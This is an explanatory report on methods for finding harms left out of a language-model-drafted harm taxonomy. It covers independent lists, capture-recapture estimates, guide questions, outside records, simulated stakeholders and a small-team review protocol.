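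The estimate is crude because it combines an average with a median. The faults that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find, which would make the draft look more harmful than it was. Tufano and colleagues warn that their study, with 24 reviews in each group, may be too small to be reliable. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one would probably include more of the faults in its draft. Even so, the results with complete drafts show that reviewers mostly keep what they are given, so the draft largely determines what the final review contains.

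Developers who used GPT-4's draft reported about four more problems per review than those who worked without one, after adjustment for the program and the developer's experience. But two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional problems 1.6 out of 3 for severity on average, compared with 2.2 for the planted faults. One of its comments suggested that a method might benefit from more explanation, but it missed a critical error that made a program convert numbers wrongly. A longer list therefore did not mean that reviewers had found more of the serious faults.

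### When people and models miss different things

A model's list can help reviewers if the model misses different things than they do. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4's suggestions with 739 human comments on 240 proposed software changes. ChatGPT-4 recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but found only 10% of the problems they had reported. The study concludes that such a tool can add an extra check to a human review but cannot replace the review or save time on it.

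The professionals who tried AHA! used its list after writing down harms on their own. Tufano and colleagues likewise recommend an automated review only after a manual one. A study cited in *Trusting the Tool* supports this order, since it found that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it.

Reviewers may prefer to see a model's review before doing their own. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the company WirelessCar Sweden in which developers tried one tool that presented a model's review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference suggests that an organisation that wants reviewers to work independently first would have to require it, though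 it is not evidence that the first tool led to better reviews.

Salience bias may cause people and models to miss the same harms. In the study of companion chatbots and griefbots, for example, people and models both largely overlooked environmental effects. Changing the order in which people and models work would do little to catch such a harm, because neither would think of it at any stage.

A high overall coverage figure can hide a gap in one kind of harm. Suppose that a system has 100 possible harms, 30 of them diffuse, and that three people and a model working independently find 88, as in Siddique's example. If the 12 missing harms are spread proportionally, the list covers about 88% of each kind. If all 12 are diffuse, the list covers every other harm but only 60% of the diffuse ones, and adding reviewers who overlook the same harms would not raise that figure.

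## Review procedures that can reveal missing harms

Reviewers need something to compare a draft with to find the harms it leaves out, such as a list that someone wrote without seeing the draft, a set of questions, a record of complaints, or the knowledge of people who have been harmed. Researchers have tested some of these procedures on engineering hazards, clinical risks and software faults, but apparently never on a harm taxonomy drafted with a language model.

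### Independent lists

Having reviewers list harms independently before they see the draft, which can narrow their search, catches harms that the model left out. This takes an hour or two per person, plus the time to merge the lists.

Potts and colleagues compared two lists of risks in a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, held separate workshops on the same day. One group spent two hours asking "what if" questions about each step of the work and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and listed 72. More than half of each list had no counterpart in the other, so either list alone would have missed many risks. The FMEA group judged 12 of its risks both very serious and worth further analysis, and 7 of these were missing from the other group's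 list. The groups used different methods and had different amounts of time, so the lists did not differ only because different people wrote them.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, describe a similar comparison at the UK Ministry of Defence. Two companies competing for a contract each kept a hazard log for the same vehicle-mounted equipment. Halfway through, one log had 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 in common. One company had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, both of which can harm people gradually. Each company spent about 350 hours on its first hazard list and related safety documents, so professional effort can still leave such gaps.

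### Estimating how many harms nobody listed

Reviewers can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many harms both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the population.

For harms, suppose that experts list *n*₁, a model lists *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists. The experts found a share *m*/*n*₂ of the model's harms. If they found the same share of all the harms, *N*, then *n*₁/*N* = *m*/*n*₂, which gives:

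*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If the experts list 40 harms, the model lists 50, and 25 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 25 = 80. The two lists together contain 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different harms, so about 15 are missing.

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) derives a more exact formula for two searchers who each try to find everything. The expected number of missing items is (*n*₁ − *m* + 1)(*n*₂ − *m* + 1)/*m*, which is 16.6 in this example. The paper's standard deviation formula gives 7.6, so a team should expect roughly 9 to 24 missing harms and not treat 15 as a precise figure.

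The result depends heavily on how the team matches entries. If it recognised only 20 of the 25 shared harms, the estimate would rise from 80 to 100. Matching often requires judgement. In the defence project, one company listed "human error" where the other had separate entries for stressful working conditions, poor training and poor manuals. Two researchers in the warfarin study agreed only moderately at first about which risks matched (0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement). They eventually counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that there were 190 risks in total, of which the two workshops had found about 110.

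Software can also miss matches. When Tetteh and colleagues compared models' safety analyses by meaning instead of by shared words, match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points higher.

The two searches must also be independent. If the experts read the draft first and repeat its entries, the overlap grows and the estimate falls, even though nobody has found anything new. The same happens if the model learned from published lists that the experts also know.

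The defence project shows how hard such figures are to interpret. At the halfway point, the estimated total was 67.5 hazards. By the end, the logs had 40 and 41 hazards with 35 in common, which gives an estimate of 47. Caseley and colleagues take the greater overlap as a sign that the companies' work had matured. But the first auditor had already counted 56 different hazards, more than the later estimate of the total. The companies may have merged some hazards or removed them by changing their designs, or the second auditor may have been more willing to treat similar hazards as the same.

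### Why salience bias makes the estimate too low

The formula assumes that every harm is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that there are 40 vivid harms, which each lister finds with probability 0.9, and 40 diffuse ones, which each lister finds with probability 0.2. On average, two independent lists would look like this:

| | Vivid harms | Diffuse harms | All harms together |
|---|---|---|---|
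| True number | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| On each list | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| On both lists | 32.4 | 1.6 | 34 |
| On at least one list | 39.6 | 14.4 | 54 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 40 | 57 |

A team that used only the combined figures would calculate 44 × 44 / 34 = 57 and conclude that it had found 54 of 57 harms, or 95%. In fact it would have found 54 of 80, and almost all of the 26 missing harms would be diffuse. Both lists contain nearly all the vivid harms, so they overlap heavily, and this overlap makes the formula underestimate the total.

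Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails most badly when one group of items is much harder to find than the rest. In such cases, they suggest treating the result as a lower bound.

Estimating the two groups separately corrects the error. The estimates are 36 × 36 / 32.4 = 40 for the vivid harms and 8 × 8 / 1.6 = 40 for the diffuse ones, which add up to the correct total of 80. The team has to label each harm as vivid or diffuse before counting, and the harms within each group must be about equally easy to find.

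The estimate also needs enough overlap among the diffuse harms, which is harder to get. If each list has eight diffuse harms, the estimate is 64 when the lists share one, 32 when they share two and about 21 when they share three. When they share none, which would happen about one time in five in this example, the formula gives no answer. Longer lists of diffuse harms would make the estimate steadier. Even when the estimate is too unsteady to use, two lists that share only one or two of their eight diffuse harms have probably missed many others.

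If people and models both overlook a harm, as they often do with environmental harms, no version of the formula can recover it, because the harm adds nothing to either list or to their overlap.

More listers improve the estimate. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested several such methods on real inspections of software requirements. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none was accurate enough. They recommend the jackknife, which allows for some faults being harder to find than others. With four listers, its simplest form takes the number of different harms found and adds three-quarters of the number that only one person found. In the example above, four listers would find about 64 of the 80 harms, including 16.5 that only one person listed. The estimate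 would be 64 + 12 = 76, much better than 57.

Another approach is to correct the estimate using past errors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that such a correction helped. Briand and colleagues found that calibration had theoretical limits, which their data confirmed. A team drafting a taxonomy could rarely try this because it would need earlier taxonomies with known gaps.

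### Questions about slow, widespread and unreported harms

Guide questions make people search where examples do not come to mind easily. The following set is based on the kinds of harm that earlier sections found to be neglected, with possible answers for the housing association's chatbot:

| Question | Kind of harm | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What could get slightly worse every month without anyone noticing? | Chronic | Staff lose the ability to write difficult letters |
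| Which small loss would matter if it happened to thousands of people? | Diffuse | Repairs take longer for tenants who write in a second language |
| Who would have a reason not to complain? | Rarely reported | Tenants in arrears follow wrong advice and keep quiet about it |
| What harm would remain if the system never made a mistake? | Harm without an error | Isolated tenants lose regular contact with staff |
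| What does the system use up? | Environmental | Electricity and water |
| What happens after a case leaves our hands? | Harm between organisations | A contractor never learns that a tenant is disabled |

At ten minutes per question, this takes each person an hour. The evidence that it would work is indirect. Models list more harms of a particular kind when the prompt names that kind, as happened when the prompt for the workplace taxonomy mentioned over-reliance. It is unknown whether the questions would help experienced reviewers.

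*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) is the closest study of people. In it, 40 young chatbot users worked through the Futures Wheel, repeatedly asking "If this occurs, what happens next?" about a companion chatbot. Every team used the question, so the study cannot show what the question added.

A fixed set of questions can also exclude harms. In the longer warfarin workshop, someone raised the problem of patients not understanding their treatment. The group "parked" the subject because it did not fit the step-by-step structure, and never added it to the final list. Potts and colleagues advise teams to record issues that seem out of scope and return to them regularly.

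A model could ask people the questions instead of answering them itself. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who worked with a model that asked questions produced more diverse ideas than people who started from a model's draft. The tasks involved product ideas and other creative work, so the benefit may not carry over to identifying harms.

### Records of how much harm occurs

Outside data can reveal harms that are common but seem too ordinary to list. The team takes the largest categories in a record, such as complaints, survey answers or causes of death, and checks that each has an entry in the draft. This takes little work if the organisation already keeps the record.

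Reviewers can also use the data to estimate a harm's burden, meaning the number of people affected multiplied by the loss to each. If 2,000 tenants each wait three extra days for a repair, the total is 6,000 days. If a breakdown delays 500 repairs by one day, the total is 500 days, although the breakdown is much more noticeable. The housing association could find the slow repairs by comparing repair times across language groups, even if no tenant complained.

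Each kind of record has gaps. Complaints leave out people who are afraid to complain or do not know that anything went wrong. Surveys can reach those people but usually cover only harms their designers thought of. Death statistics omit nonfatal harms. A new system has no record, so a team would have to use data on the service it replaces.

Potts and colleagues compared their two workshops with earlier incident investigations, staff interviews and the minutes of the service's governance board. The investigations and interviews had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but both workshops' lists largely omitted it. Neither workshop mentioned hygiene or safe needle handling, even though the clinics took blood samples.

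Both groups had worked from the same diagram, which covered only the parts of the work under the service's control. The estimate of 190 risks therefore has the weakness described above, since the overlap between two lists provides little information about an area that both groups left out. A second workshop had not exposed that area, but comparison with outside records did. However, the records did not measure burden, and there seems to be no similar test using mortality figures, complaints or surveys.

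### Reviewers who have experienced the harm

People who have been harmed may know of problems that were never recorded. The housing association could show the draft to a repair contractor, a former housing officer and a few tenants who write in a second language, and ask them what it leaves out. The association would have to find these people, pay them and perhaps hire an interpreter.

The case for involving affected people in the review rests mostly on common sense. The warfarin workshops included pharmacists, administrators and software developers but no patients, and patients' understanding is missing from both lists. The governance board, which did include patient representatives, raised some matters that the workshops had missed, such as whether the rooms were suitable for a clinic. This suggests that involving patients helps, but the board also met many times and included doctors, which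 may explain the difference.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 13 of the 40 participants said technology had harmed them, for example through loss of privacy or over-reliance. The experiment compared teams that started from different lists of risks, so it did not test whether experiencing harm makes someone a better reviewer.

Professional experience does not guarantee a thorough review either. Caseley and colleagues cite earlier research where, in one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

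### Simulated stakeholders

A language model can play a tenant or a contractor in minutes, so reviewers may be tempted to simulate stakeholders instead of recruiting people. The tool built by Zhou and colleagues starts with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator. In each role, the model names other stakeholders the system affects, and the tool repeats this step until no new roles appear or it reaches a set number of rounds. The tool then links the roles in a network, and the model lists risks for each role after receiving the risks listed for neighbouring roles. One version gives the highest rank to risks from roles that connect otherwise separate groups. For a companion chatbot, a simulated parent suggested that children might come to rely on it too much.

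The researchers compared the results with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops. Only 108 of these (44%) matched any risk from the tool or from the simpler methods tested alongside it. On a five-point scale for novelty, the tool's best version scored about 1.1 points higher than a single model. But the researchers scored only risks that matched one from the workshops, so the score is not evidence that the simulation found harms people had missed.

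A second experiment is more encouraging. Six teams of chatbot users started from a list of simulated risks and five from a list of the practitioners' risks. The teams with simulated risks then listed more risks, including more systemic ones and more in the category of socioeconomic and environmental harm, which earlier lists often neglected. Eleven teams is a small sample, and no team started without a list. Even so, simulated risks may be a useful prompt for people who then think of further risks themselves.

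Other research gives reasons not to replace real people with simulated ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer survey questions as people with particular demographic traits. None predicted individuals' answers better than the best simple statistical method. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that method. They also stereotyped people by their politics, which on some questions explained about 1.5% of the variation in real answers but up to 67% in the models' answers. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

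A simulated tenant who speaks English as a second language might raise the obvious worry about translation and miss what real tenants care about more. Stereotyping matters less when listing harms than when predicting survey answers, because even a stereotyped character can suggest a harm worth checking. But a team should not conclude that a harm is absent or unimportant just because no simulated person mentioned it.

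*Synthetic Founders* (2025) compared simulated startup founders with real ones. The simulated founders shared some of the real founders' concerns, omitted others and added some of their own. More elaborate instructions may not prevent these differences. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of simulated participants in website testing, detailed personas and step-by-step reasoning had only superficial effects.

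Yadav and colleagues' method has a narrower use because their simulated stakeholders chose from a fixed list of risks. The choices can suggest who might care about a listed risk but cannot reveal a missing one. One of the nine stakeholders for the fraud-detection system chose no risks under any wording of the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that simulated stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real situations.

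### Drafts from several models

A second model might list harms that the first leaves out, and producing another draft takes little effort beyond the time needed to merge it. Tetteh and colleagues used their STPA tool with models from five vendors to analyse an emergency brake, a drug pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183, with the other three models in between. Running the same model again usually gave a similar number, so a team that relies on one model could get a thin analysis every time without realising it.

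Pooling results from several models helped less than the differences between their results suggest. When four models analysed the STPA tool itself, their combined results covered 25 of 29 safety principles, as many as Claude Sonnet 4 covered alone. Choosing one strong model may therefore matter more than adding weaker ones. But the count depends on particular wording, so the models could have contributed different hazards without changing it.

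The tool's completeness checks can also mislead. In one analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 filled all 156 slots for unsafe control actions and linked each action to a hazard and a constraint to prevent it. The researchers point out that this chain is "closed by construction", so the perfect result shows that the analysis is internally consistent, not that its list of hazards is complete. The study did not include an analysis by human experts, which could have revealed missing hazards.

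Asking one model for more unusual harms may not work either. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), telling GPT-4o to make its product ideas bolder greatly reduced their diversity. People working without AI produced the most diverse ideas, which is another reason to collect their lists separately.

### A review protocol for a small team

Four people could carry out the following review in about two working days. The times are rough guesses. "Tested" means tested on engineering hazards, clinical risks or software faults.

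| Step | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the scope and start a separate list for harms outside it | 30 minutes | Untested, but Potts and colleagues recommend it |
| 2. List harms individually before anyone sees a model's draft | 1 hour each | Tested: independent lists differ widely |
| 3. Answer the six guide questions individually and add to the lists | 1 hour each | Untested |
| 4. Get drafts from two strong models, with separate requests for environmental and other neglected harms | 1 hour | Partly tested: naming a harm helps, but a second model may add little |
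| 5. Have two people match the entries by meaning and record who listed each harm | Half a day | Tested: expect disagreement at first |
| 6. Label each harm as vivid or diffuse and estimate how many are missing from each group | 1 hour | Partly tested: estimates are usually too low, and nobody has tried separate groups for harms |
| 7. Compare the merged list with two outside records, such as complaints and a survey | Half a day | Partly tested: other kinds of record exposed gaps in one clinical service |
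| 8. Ask three people whom the system affects what is missing | Half a day | Untested |
| 9. Rate each harm by its total effect on everyone, and give a reason for every deletion | 2 hours | Untested |

For step 6, the team should apply the jackknife to only the four people's lists, because the models' training data may include the same published taxonomies. If most diffuse harms each appear on only one person's list, the search is unfinished, and two or three new people should repeat steps 2 and 3. A team with a single afternoon could do steps 2, 3 and 7, using whichever record it already has.
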